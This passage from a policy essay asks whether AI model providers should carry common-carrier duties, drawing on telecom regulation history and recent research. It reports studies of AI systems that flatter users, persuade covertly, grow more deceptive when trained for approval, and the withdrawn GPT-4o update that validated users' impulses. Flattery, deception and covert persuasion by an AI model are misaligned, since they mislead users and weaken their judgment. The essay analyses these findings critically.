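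Phone companies also let other businesses add charges to customers' bills, and dishonest sellers added charges customers had never agreed to, which is called cramming. In 2011 the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that landline bills carried about 300 million third-party charges a year, worth more than $2 billion, and that many were unauthorized. Phone companies had earned well over $1 billion from third-party billing in a decade.

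The practice then spread to mobile phones. The FTC alleged that AT&T kept at least 35% of each charge, or about $3.50 of a typical $9.99 monthly fee. AT&T settled for $105 million in October 2014 and T-Mobile for at least $90 million that December. In May 2015, Verizon settled for $90 million and Sprint for $68 million.

Billing for other businesses was not a common carrier service, so the companies could refuse these sellers. They kept billing for the sellers even as they told Congress that the law prevented them from blocking robocalls. A model provider that took a percentage of sales in other companies' apps would have a similar reason to tolerate manipulative apps, whether or not it had a duty to serve them.

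Rupy pointed out that the FTC has no jurisdiction over common carriers, although a federal appeals court later confirmed that this exemption covers only their carrier services. If Congress made model providers carriers under communications law without preserving the FTC's authority, that could weaken the ban on deceptive practices that now covers hidden commissions.

### What a persuasive model offers a paying customer

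Unlike a telephone line, an AI model can write a swindler's arguments as well as carry them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI models and skilled human persuaders were in four experiments with 6,923 people.

In the main experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than that. Forty-three of the debaters later practiced against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still moved people 4.1 points more than they did.

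Speed and volume seem to explain the difference. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. A customer willing to lie would therefore lose little persuasiveness by doing so.

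The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to a fundraiser.

The fundraisers earned £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation. An AI that wrote five 300-word replies would use about 2,000 tokens, which would cost two cents at a hypothetical price of $10 per million, not counting the text it reads. A million such conversations would bring the provider only $20,000. That is very little compared with the damage a scandal could do, so a well-known provider has good reason to refuse a customer like this if the law allows it.

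But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also volunteered for a paid study, while a real campaign would have to find people willing to talk to its AI for 14 minutes.

An assistant that people already use could avoid that problem by slipping its arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* with 3,160 American voters, who first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject was relevant. Some of the other participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation about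 it at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion on a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect may be zero. One conversation of open persuasion moved it by 21 points. Although the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create openings, the hidden persuader raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. People whose chatbot raised it more often were no more persuaded. Users also rated this chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it.

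Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, so a company that also retrained its model might persuade users more effectively. Their result is reassuring about politics in a general-purpose assistant, but less so about shopping or specialized products. Someone who asks for a hotel gives the chatbot an opening to promote one, and hidden persuasion had a large effect in the e-book experiment. A debt adviser or voting guide built on a provider's model would have an opening to influence the user in every conversation, and the provider would have a duty to serve its developer.

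### The campaigns that OpenAI shut out

Some customers already use models for covert influence. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). By OpenAI's account, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research center in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators posed as seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names, but the operators' AI-written social media comments seem to have drawn little attention.

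Neither campaign seems to have depended on the long conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. ChatGPT mainly made text cheaper to produce, and the operators still needed fake identities and willing publishers. OpenAI's ban probably raised their costs without stopping them, since they could switch to a downloadable model. Still, OpenAI could act as soon as it was convinced, without proving anything to a regulator or worrying that the operators might sue for access.

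### Any lawful use, or exceptions for deception

One 2026 essay compares AI models to the telephone network and proposes that customers who pay for a model's answers should be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Its main aim is to let customers train competing models on those answers. But manipulation is often lawful too, so a provider under this rule would have to serve many customers it now rejects.

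Ramzanali and Rajan's draft neutrality law has an exception for "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", and they accept that providers may refuse criminals and slow down spammers. The word "deceptive" seems to cover some conduct that no law forbids. The draft also requires providers only to treat similar customers equally, not to serve everyone, so a provider could probably turn away all political consultancies, but not only those working for one party.

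Assuming the exception does let providers refuse service, the two rules would probably work like this:

| Customer | Any lawful use | Vanderbilt draft |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign agents faking leaked documents | May refuse if sanctions or fraud law applies | May refuse |
| Domestic consultancy writing as invented journalists | Must serve, unless a specific law forbids it | May refuse as deceptive |
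| Openly labeled chatbot that argues with voters | Must serve | May refuse only if it refuses similar campaigns |
| Companion app that flatters lonely users so they keep paying | Must serve | Unclear, since flattery may not count as deception |
| Honest travel assistant that competes with the provider's | Must serve | Must serve on the same terms as similar customers |

Neither rule would require a provider to refuse anyone. Similarly, the FCC's 2017 and 2019 decisions allowed phone companies to block calls but did not require them to. A provider that earned a share of the companion app's subscription revenue could keep serving the app under either rule.

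### Who decides, and how a refused customer appeals

For now, each provider decides for itself which uses to prohibit. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the rules that 30 developers impose on their users and found 127 different prohibitions. Twenty-six of the developers banned misinformation or disinformation, but only nine had a rule about political content. The developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules, and some used the rules to keep out competitors.

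This discretion is a kind of political power. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could favor one side in a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If the three leading providers accepted one party's canvassing chatbots and rejected the other's, the result could be worse than if they served both. Either a duty to serve or an evenly applied ban on all such chatbots would prevent that.

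Governments could define unacceptable uses instead, but they have interests of their own. Klyman notes that Chinese guidance lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, including subverting state power. More narrowly, lawmakers could define a few forms of deception, let providers apply the definitions, and let refused customers appeal to someone other than the provider.

The robocall rules offer a model for appeals. The FCC said in 2019 that a reasonable call-blocking program would give legitimate callers a contact point and a way to resolve complaints, and that callers could also petition the agency. The TRACED Act made the complaint process free for callers. Regulators could require an AI provider to tell a refused customer which rule the customer broke and what evidence the provider relied on.

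Quick review matters more for AI customers than for most callers. Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice, and a startup that loses its model might not survive months of waiting for a decision on its petition. But if the provider had to continue service during a 30-day review, a scam that held 10,000 conversations a day could hold another 300,000. Letting a suspected customer continue at a much lower volume would limit both harms, though it would still hurt an honest startup with many users.

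The penalties for wrongly refusing a customer also affect how willing a provider is to refuse anyone. Suppose a provider suspects 100 small customers of running scams and is right about 90 of them, and each brings in $200 of profit a year. Dropping all 100 would cost it $20,000 in annual profit. If each wrongly refused customer could win $50,000 in damages, the ten mistakes would cost another $500,000. The provider would do better to keep serving all 100 unless the 90 scams threatened to do more than $520,000 of damage to its reputation. A safe harbor for honest mistakes, like the one the TRACED Act tried to give phone companies, would remove the $500,000 in damages.

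### Safety as a pretext

A safe harbor also makes dishonest refusals easier. Phone companies had little to gain from blocking a school's calls, but a model provider may gain a lot from cutting off a competitor. The provider could claim to be preventing harm, as AT&T did with the Carterfone. It might reject a popular companion app, saying the app manipulates lonely people, when its own assistant is starting to attract the same users.

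The provider might be right that the app manipulates users. A regulator would have to ask whether the provider published the rule before the dispute, whether it could show examples of the manipulation, and whether it had dropped other customers for the same conduct. A sudden refusal soon after the provider launched a competing product would be suspicious but would not prove bad faith.

Lawmakers could also borrow from the FCC's requirement of competitive neutrality and give the safe harbor only to providers that apply the same rule to their own products. A provider that wanted to expel the companion app for flattering users into staying would then have to stop its own assistant from doing the same, or risk paying damages if the expulsion turned out to be wrong.

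## Sycophancy and competition for users

An AI assistant can flatter people without a sponsor, because flattery can come from the ordinary way companies train their models. A provider that had to stop its assistant from doing this would first have to find the source. Common carrier duties are supposed to increase competition for users, which might discourage flattery or make it worse.

### How training teaches a model to please

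Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the developers score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Part of the score usually comes from people, who pick the better of two answers. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices.

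Suppose a man writes that antibiotics will cure his cold. One answer agrees with him and another corrects him. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, perhaps because it sounds kinder. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive what training does with a preference like this. In an idealized version of the process,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × *e*^(β × reward)

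where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. In the standard reward model, the reward gap between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Here that is ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. A model that agreed with the man 40% of the time before training would agree 50% of the time at β = 1, 69% at β = 3 and 84% at β = 5. The raters leaned only slightly toward agreement, but hard training turns a slight lean into a strong habit. A model that was already nearly certain of the facts would change much less. If it agreed 1% of the time at first, it would agree about 3% of the time at β = 3.

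Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with users' mistakes above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the best-scoring reply from larger batches, the model agreed more often on those questions and less often on the others. Across all the questions, a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

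Raters' preference for agreeable answers may be weaker than people often assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, measured it in three datasets of human choices. Crowdworkers picking the more helpful answer chose the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in a survey of people in five countries. Some of this preference was reasonable, because the user was often right.

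In the worrying cases, where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 among the crowdworkers and −2.3 in the five-country survey. People may be more forgiving of flattery in answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect something similar, since a person who writes a question and then rates the answers may share the mistake in the question. The three collections differ in too many other ways to settle this, but a thumbs-up in an assistant always comes from the person who asked the question.

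Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't reliably prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges reward values they thought likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and empathy. A small model trained this way wrongly agreed with users about 3 points more often than one whose judges gave those values less weight. The largest effect they found came after training, when placing a profile of the user just before the question raised wrongful agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. An assistant that remembers more about a user may therefore also flatter that user more.

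Users who like the answers return, renew their subscriptions and leave more ratings, which the company can use to train the next version.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

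OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI thought that each change looked helpful alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and none of its standard tests measured sycophancy. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called wrong. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether people liked the model, and flattery probably improves that result.

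This is OpenAI's early account of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effects of the different changes. But it fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, and no advertiser was involved. Though no law required it to do either, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials look good.

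### What flattery does to people's judgment

The most widely reported evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). Across thousands of requests for personal advice, 11 models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. The models also responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

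They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. Those who got the endorsing AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one.

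But the experiments had no neutral AI for comparison, so some of the difference could come from the disapproving replies, which may have pushed people toward apologizing for things that were not entirely their fault.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared flattering advice with no advice and found a more reassuring result. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how much tax somebody owed. For each decision, they said which way they were leaning, then decided either immediately or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

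The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. But it didn't simply harden people's views, because those leaning in opposite directions moved closer together by a modest 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected the two sides to move further apart. People seem to have picked up facts and counterarguments despite the flattery, and they became slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer.

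A chatbot instructed to make people feel confident in the view they leaned toward did less to bring them together, though it still didn't push them apart compared with no chat. The two studies cover different situations. Someone estimating a tax bill can use the numbers in a flattering reply, while someone asking whether she was unfair to her sister may get little from the reply except the verdict.

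### Whether people prefer flattery

In the *Science* experiments, people rated flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the flattering AI. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral option. They had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the roughly 33% expected if they had no preference. People who chose the flattering one more often said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

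In another of their studies, 1,364 people either talked to one of these AIs about personal matters every other day for three weeks or used none. People who used the flattering AI felt more understood by it as the weeks passed, although it had no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others, so the difference was in how they felt about other people's company.

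Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants considered an extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Participants were also a little less willing to use it again, though that result was weak. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence above, because the ordinary chatbot already flattered them. People may prefer some flattery to none but dislike a great deal of it, and the GPT-4o update may have exceeded the amount they like. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Their ordinary chatbot was about average in sycophancy, and they found no trend toward more sycophancy over time. Companies may already be supplying roughly the amount of flattery that users like, which is more than an honest adviser would give.

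### What the carrier duties would change

The duty to serve would guarantee developers access to the model, including any tendency to flatter users that it learned in training. The nondiscrimination duty would guarantee that no developer gets a better version than the others, so the model would flatter users equally for all of them. Neither duty would change who rates the answers or what the raters like. A fixed price wouldn't either, because training would use a thumbs-up the same way whether the subscription costs $15 or $20.

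A revenue cap that counted advertising would do somewhat more, since a provider that had reached the cap would no longer profit when flattery lengthened conversations. It would then have one less reason to keep a training signal that rewards flattery. But OpenAI's account suggests that the company also used ratings because they were a convenient measure of answer quality, and a provider with capped revenue would still need such a measure.

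Lawmakers could in principle extend the nondiscrimination duty to an assistant's answers. Suppose two sisters quarrel over who should look after their mother, and each describes the quarrel to the same assistant. If it tells both that they are right, its judgment depends on who is asking. An auditor could write a thousand such quarrels, submit each from both sides with the same facts, and count how often the assistant sides with both people, without deciding who was right. The Vanderbilt draft doesn't extend the duty this far. There are also good reasons for an assistant to treat people differently in other ways, such as being gentler with someone who is grieving.

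The duties could also affect sycophancy indirectly. Equal terms should make it easier for new assistants to enter the market, so the effect on sycophancy depends on whether competition increases or reduces it.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models to beat a competitor. They had two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions of every message, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini with different biographies, chose between them. El and Zou trained each model on the winning versions and on the audience's stated reasons. They then had each trained model compete against its original version and used GPT-4o to check the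 messages for deception and other harms.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Deceptive messages, before and after | Other harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | Not measured |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | Not measured |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populist rhetoric, 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populist rhetoric, 26.7% → 29.9% |
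| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging harmful acts, 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging harmful acts, 1.6% → 1.9% |

Nearly every gain came with more harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which was not in the product description. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more readers and spread less false information.

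The paper's headline figures are more dramatic. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14% rise in deception, but the Llama version with the 6.3-point gain had only about a 6% rise in deception, and the 14% comes from a version trained differently. The election figures combine two different models. The social media figures do belong together, and the 188.6% increase in false information is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the last row.

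GPT-4o mini simulated the customers, voters and readers, so the experiment shows what persuades that model more than what persuades people. El and Zou ran one check with humans, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. That is close to the simulated result, but it covers only one task and one model. The trained models were also far smaller than those behind the leading assistants. The experiment does support the narrower claim that training a model only for approval can make it more deceptive, even if the developer never asks for deception.

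### Why competition might reduce flattery

The opposing argument is that users who can easily switch will leave an assistant that serves them badly. Economists have modeled this most fully for advertising. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a provider that decides, for each request from a free user, whether to show an ad beside the answer. An ad earns money now, while an ad-free answer builds up good experience that makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. In the model, the provider should show the ad only when the immediate income is worth more than the loyalty lost.

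Stronger competitors reduce what a provider can expect to earn from an ad. In the model, the chance that a user accepts an answer is *e*^*v* ÷ (*e*^*v* + *e*^*w*), where *v* is how much she values the answer and *w* is how much she values the best alternative. If *v* is 1 and *w* is 0, she accepts 73% of the time. If a rival improves until *w* is also 1, she accepts 50% of the time, so an ad worth 2.5 cents when seen brings in about 1.25 cents on average instead of 1.8. Loyalty also becomes more valuable when users are harder to keep. Zhang and colleagues conclude that competition pushes providers toward ad-free answers, and that heavy advertising is most viable where competition is weak.

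Zhang and colleagues partly assume the second effect. They require that the long-term advantage of ad-free answers does not shrink too much as rivals improve, and they illustrate the results with simulated users. Their model also assumes that subscribers never cancel.

More importantly, users in this model can see the ads and dislike them, whereas they might not notice flattery and might enjoy it. Suppose a flattering answer feels slightly better than an honest one, so that *v* rises from 1 to 1.2. The chance that the user accepts the answer rises from 73% to 77% with a weak rival and from 50% to 55% with an equally good one, so the provider gains more from flattery when competition is stronger. If the user instead recognizes the flattery and dislikes it by the same amount, *v* falls to 0.8, and the provider loses about 4 points with the weak rival and 5 with the strong one. In both cases,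 competition strengthens the provider's incentive to give users the answers they prefer.

### Whether users can tell

The disagreement between *Moloch's Bargain* and the advertising model therefore depends largely on whether users can tell honest help from help that merely pleases them. A flattering assistant risks losing users who can tell the difference, while an honest one looks worse to users who can't.

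Evidence is mixed on whether people recognize sycophancy. When asked, participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated very sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than restrained ones, and the difference was very large by the usual standards of psychology. But in the *Science* experiments, people who talked to the flattering AI called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as people who talked to the critical one. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it without reducing its effect on their judgment.

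Experience with AI may help users resist flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, opposing sides converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users learn to discount flattery, much as people discount a salesman's enthusiasm. But users who have learned to discount one level of flattery can still be misled by a higher one.

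The effect of competition also depends on whether people find out that an answer was wrong. If an assistant praises a program that doesn't run, the programmer learns this within seconds and can try another model. The woman with the café plan may learn a year later that she forgot the rent, and someone whose assistant wrongly told her she was right about her sister may never find out. Competition should therefore discourage flattery much more in coding and arithmetic than in personal advice, where people also seem to enjoy it most.

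Some people would choose flattery even if they recognized it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, found that some users feared it would validate harmful thoughts, while others valued its affirmation as a kind of therapy. A lonely person who knowingly seeks encouragement is not obviously a victim of manipulation. Ibrahim and colleagues' finding is more troubling because their participants chose the flattering AI for how it made them feel, even though they did not consider its advice the most objective.

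Competition could still serve the other 45% in that experiment, who chose the neutral or the challenging AI. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that a single default could not suit 500 million people. With access to models on equal terms, a startup could build a blunt assistant for these users on the least flattering model, though the people who most need contradicting may be the least likely to pay for it.

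### A monopoly has less need to please

A provider without competitors would gain less from flattery. In the earlier example, flattery added about $36 to the value of a subscriber who brings in $17 a month after costs. Suppose instead that there is only one provider, and 98% of its subscribers renew each month because the alternative is to give up AI. Each subscriber is then worth about $850. If flattery leads a subscriber to send 50 extra messages a month without changing whether she renews, it costs the company 50 cents a month, or $25 over the 50 months she would stay on average.

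By the same arithmetic, the monopoly would have less reason to improve its assistant. If better tax advice also cost 50 cents a month per subscriber, the monopoly would lose $25 by providing it, while a provider facing competition would gain if the better advice kept enough people from leaving. The monopoly would also have less reason to correct mistakes. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and it had reason to hurry because its users could switch to another assistant.

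The flattery would not disappear either. The monopoly would still need some way to score answers during training. If it used customer ratings, its assistant would develop the same lean toward agreement that Shapira and colleagues describe, and no rival would be selling a blunter one. If the monopoly sold enough advertising, the extra messages would also bring in more money than they cost.

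## Whether carrier duties would protect the leading companies from competition

The monopoly in that example would have less reason to flatter users, but it could steer their purchases with little risk, since users who resented the steering would have nowhere else to go. If carrier duties shielded today's leading AI companies from new competitors, the duties could make it safer for those companies to take hidden commissions, even while guaranteeing application developers equal treatment. Economists have long suspected that regulated companies often want this kind of protection.

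### Why an industry might want regulation

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit, a view economists call capture theory.

Stigler thought an industry would usually rather have a government protect it from newcomers than give it money. Suppose ten ferry companies share a subsidy of $100 million a year. The money attracts ten more companies, and each one's share falls from $10 million to $5 million. If the government instead refuses to license new ferries, the original ten don't have to share the benefit with newcomers. Industries also seek rules that hold back substitutes, as butter producers do with margarine, and official prices that stop companies from undercutting each other.

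Stigler's best evidence concerns trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from railroads by 1930. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, weight limits were stricter where railroads relied on short hauls and looser where farmers owned many trucks. These two factors and road quality explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

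Capture theory has trouble explaining how regulation begins and ends. Industries have opposed new regulation too often for the theory to account for all of it (ProMarket, 2021). According to another ProMarket article, Stigler himself admitted to having only a "modicum" of evidence, and American governments abolished much of the regulation he described within about fifteen years.

### Whether the 1887 railroad law helped the railroads

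Railroads had good reason to want a law against secret discounts. From 1880 to 1886, the lines that carried grain from Chicago to New York ran a legal cartel, and any member could take business from the others by secretly cutting its price. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) describe the cartel as going through periods of instability. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned rebates and made railroads publish their rates, so it may have helped them police one another, although it also stopped them from sharing traffic or revenue.

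After the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, railroad rates for short hauls fell and rates for long hauls rose somewhat. Some historians cite the lower short-haul rates as evidence that the Act protected shippers, while others cite the higher long-haul rates as evidence that it protected a railroad cartel. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) argue in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* that both changes resulted from a clause limiting a railroad's power to charge more for a short haul than for a longer one on the same line.

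Suppose a railroad charges $60 a carload both on a long route, where it has competitors, and on a short one, where it has none. Each carload costs $30 to haul. If it cuts the long-haul price to $55, it wins 300 more carloads and makes $25 on each, or $7,500. It also loses $5 on each of the 500 long-haul carloads it already carries, for a net gain of $5,000. Under the clause, it also has to cut the short-haul price to $55. That costs it $6,000 on 1,200 carloads, so unless the lower price attracts much more short-haul freight, the railroad earns more by leaving both prices alone. Every railroad in this position competes less hard for long-haul freight, without any agreement among them.

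Share prices suggest that investors expected both railroads and some shippers to gain. Gilligan and colleagues studied monthly returns from 1884 to 1888 around the October 1886 Supreme Court decision that ended state regulation of interstate traffic and around the first months of the new Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). After adjusting for wider market movements, they found that the two events raised railroad shares by about 6% on average and the shares of coal companies, which were major short-haul shippers, by about 16%.

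They also argue that a law meant to strengthen cartels should have helped most where cartels had been failing, and they found no such pattern. Southern railroads, which already had the most successful cartel, gained 13%. But the comparison covers only five groups of railroads, and the Chicago–New York lines, whose cartel had often broken down, gained 11%.

Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, also found that railroad shares rose with the Act and fell in the 1890s when courts weakened the ICC. She concludes that railroads welcomed regulation because it helped them enforce cartels. But one of those court decisions also weakened the short-haul clause, so the fall fits Gilligan and colleagues' explanation too.

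Neither result is very secure. Binder's *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data* (1985) examined twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that tests like these had surprisingly little power to detect their effects, partly because investors usually saw the changes coming. In a companion article, *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice*, Gilligan and his coauthors found that the ICC's early rulings took back some of the railroads' gains.

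The railroads don't seem to have driven the votes in Congress. In July 1886 the House preferred a bill by John Reagan of Texas to a milder one by 134 votes to 104, and representatives from the former Confederacy backed Reagan's bill by 57 to 4. Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, found that a representative's general attitude to big business predicted these votes better than his district's railroad interests did. The final Act was a compromise with the Senate.

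Opponents of the railroads seem to have pushed the Act through, but many railroads probably profited from it because existing lines competed less on price. The Act did not require a licence to build a new railroad, so it did not keep new competitors out.

### Trucks, airlines and telephones

Congress put trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1935. The economist Thomas Gale Moore writes in Econlib that state regulators and the ICC had lobbied for the change, but the main pressure came from the railroads, which were losing business to trucks. New trucking companies then needed a certificate of "public convenience and necessity". Existing companies could get one automatically if they documented their earlier service, but the Cato Institute reports that the ICC granted fewer than a third of some 89,000 such applications.

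The ICC usually refused newcomers if they would harm existing truckers, for example by lowering their profits (Rose 1988, *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation*). Moore adds that it could refuse even when nobody offered the proposed service, if a licensed trucker said he would like to offer it. Truckers also had to file their prices thirty days in advance, and if a competitor protested, the ICC normally suspended the new price while it investigated. From 1948, truckers could legally set prices together.

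The price of trucking licences is the clearest measure of how much the rules protected existing firms. By the 1970s, the right to carry certain goods on certain routes sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars, and its value fell to almost nothing once the ICC began granting licences freely. Shipping goods exempt from the rules cost 20% to 40% less than shipping the same goods under them. The number of interstate trucking firms rose from 16,000 in 1975 to more than 33,000 in 1985, while prices fell by nearly 20% after inflation. The truckers' main trade association and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, had both opposed the change.

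Airlines had even stronger protection. The Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, never licensed a new airline for the main interstate routes. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* counts 79 applications from 1950 onward, many from airlines that wanted to offer lower fares. In 1978, Congress voted to end these controls.

AT&T's protection from competition began with the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, in which it agreed to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines and to stop buying competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* describes what followed. Independents could reach AT&T's customers, but they couldn't compete for them or build a rival long-distance network. From 1917 the Justice Department let AT&T buy an independent system if it sold the same number of connections to independents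 elsewhere, and these trades increasingly left one company in each territory. Congress lifted the restriction on purchases in 1921, and regulators approved 271 of AT&T's 274 purchase requests.

| Rule | Where it applied | What happened to newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Licence that existing companies could oppose | Trucking from 1935, airlines from 1938 | Few got into trucking, and none onto the main air routes |
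| Prices that competitors could protest in advance | Trucking | Undercutting an established company became difficult |
| Trades of territory | Telephones from 1917 | Most areas ended up with one company |
| Right to connect, without a right to compete | Telephones from 1913 | Independents survived but could not challenge Bell |
| Right to attach equipment | Telephones from 1968 | Dozens of startups made modems |
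| Equal access for all long-distance companies | Telephones from 1984 | MCI, Sprint and others made long distance a cheap, standard product |

Licences, price protests and trades of territory let officials or established companies decide who could compete, where, and at what price. Access rights more often let competitors in, provided newcomers could use them to win the established company's own customers.

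Equal access to an AI model's API would help a startup win users from the provider's own assistant, as the 1984 rule helped long-distance companies. But it would not help anyone build a competing model, and it might reduce the demand for one, because a developer who no longer fears losing access has less reason to pay for a second supplier. The law could therefore weaken competition among model providers even as it strengthens competition among the assistants that run on their models.

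Access rules can also fail to last. Brookings observes that "scale won" after the 1996 Telecommunications Act opened local telephone markets to competition. Mergers still concentrated the industry, even though the FCC issued more than 100 rules and other decisions to carry out the Act.

### How concentrated the AI market is

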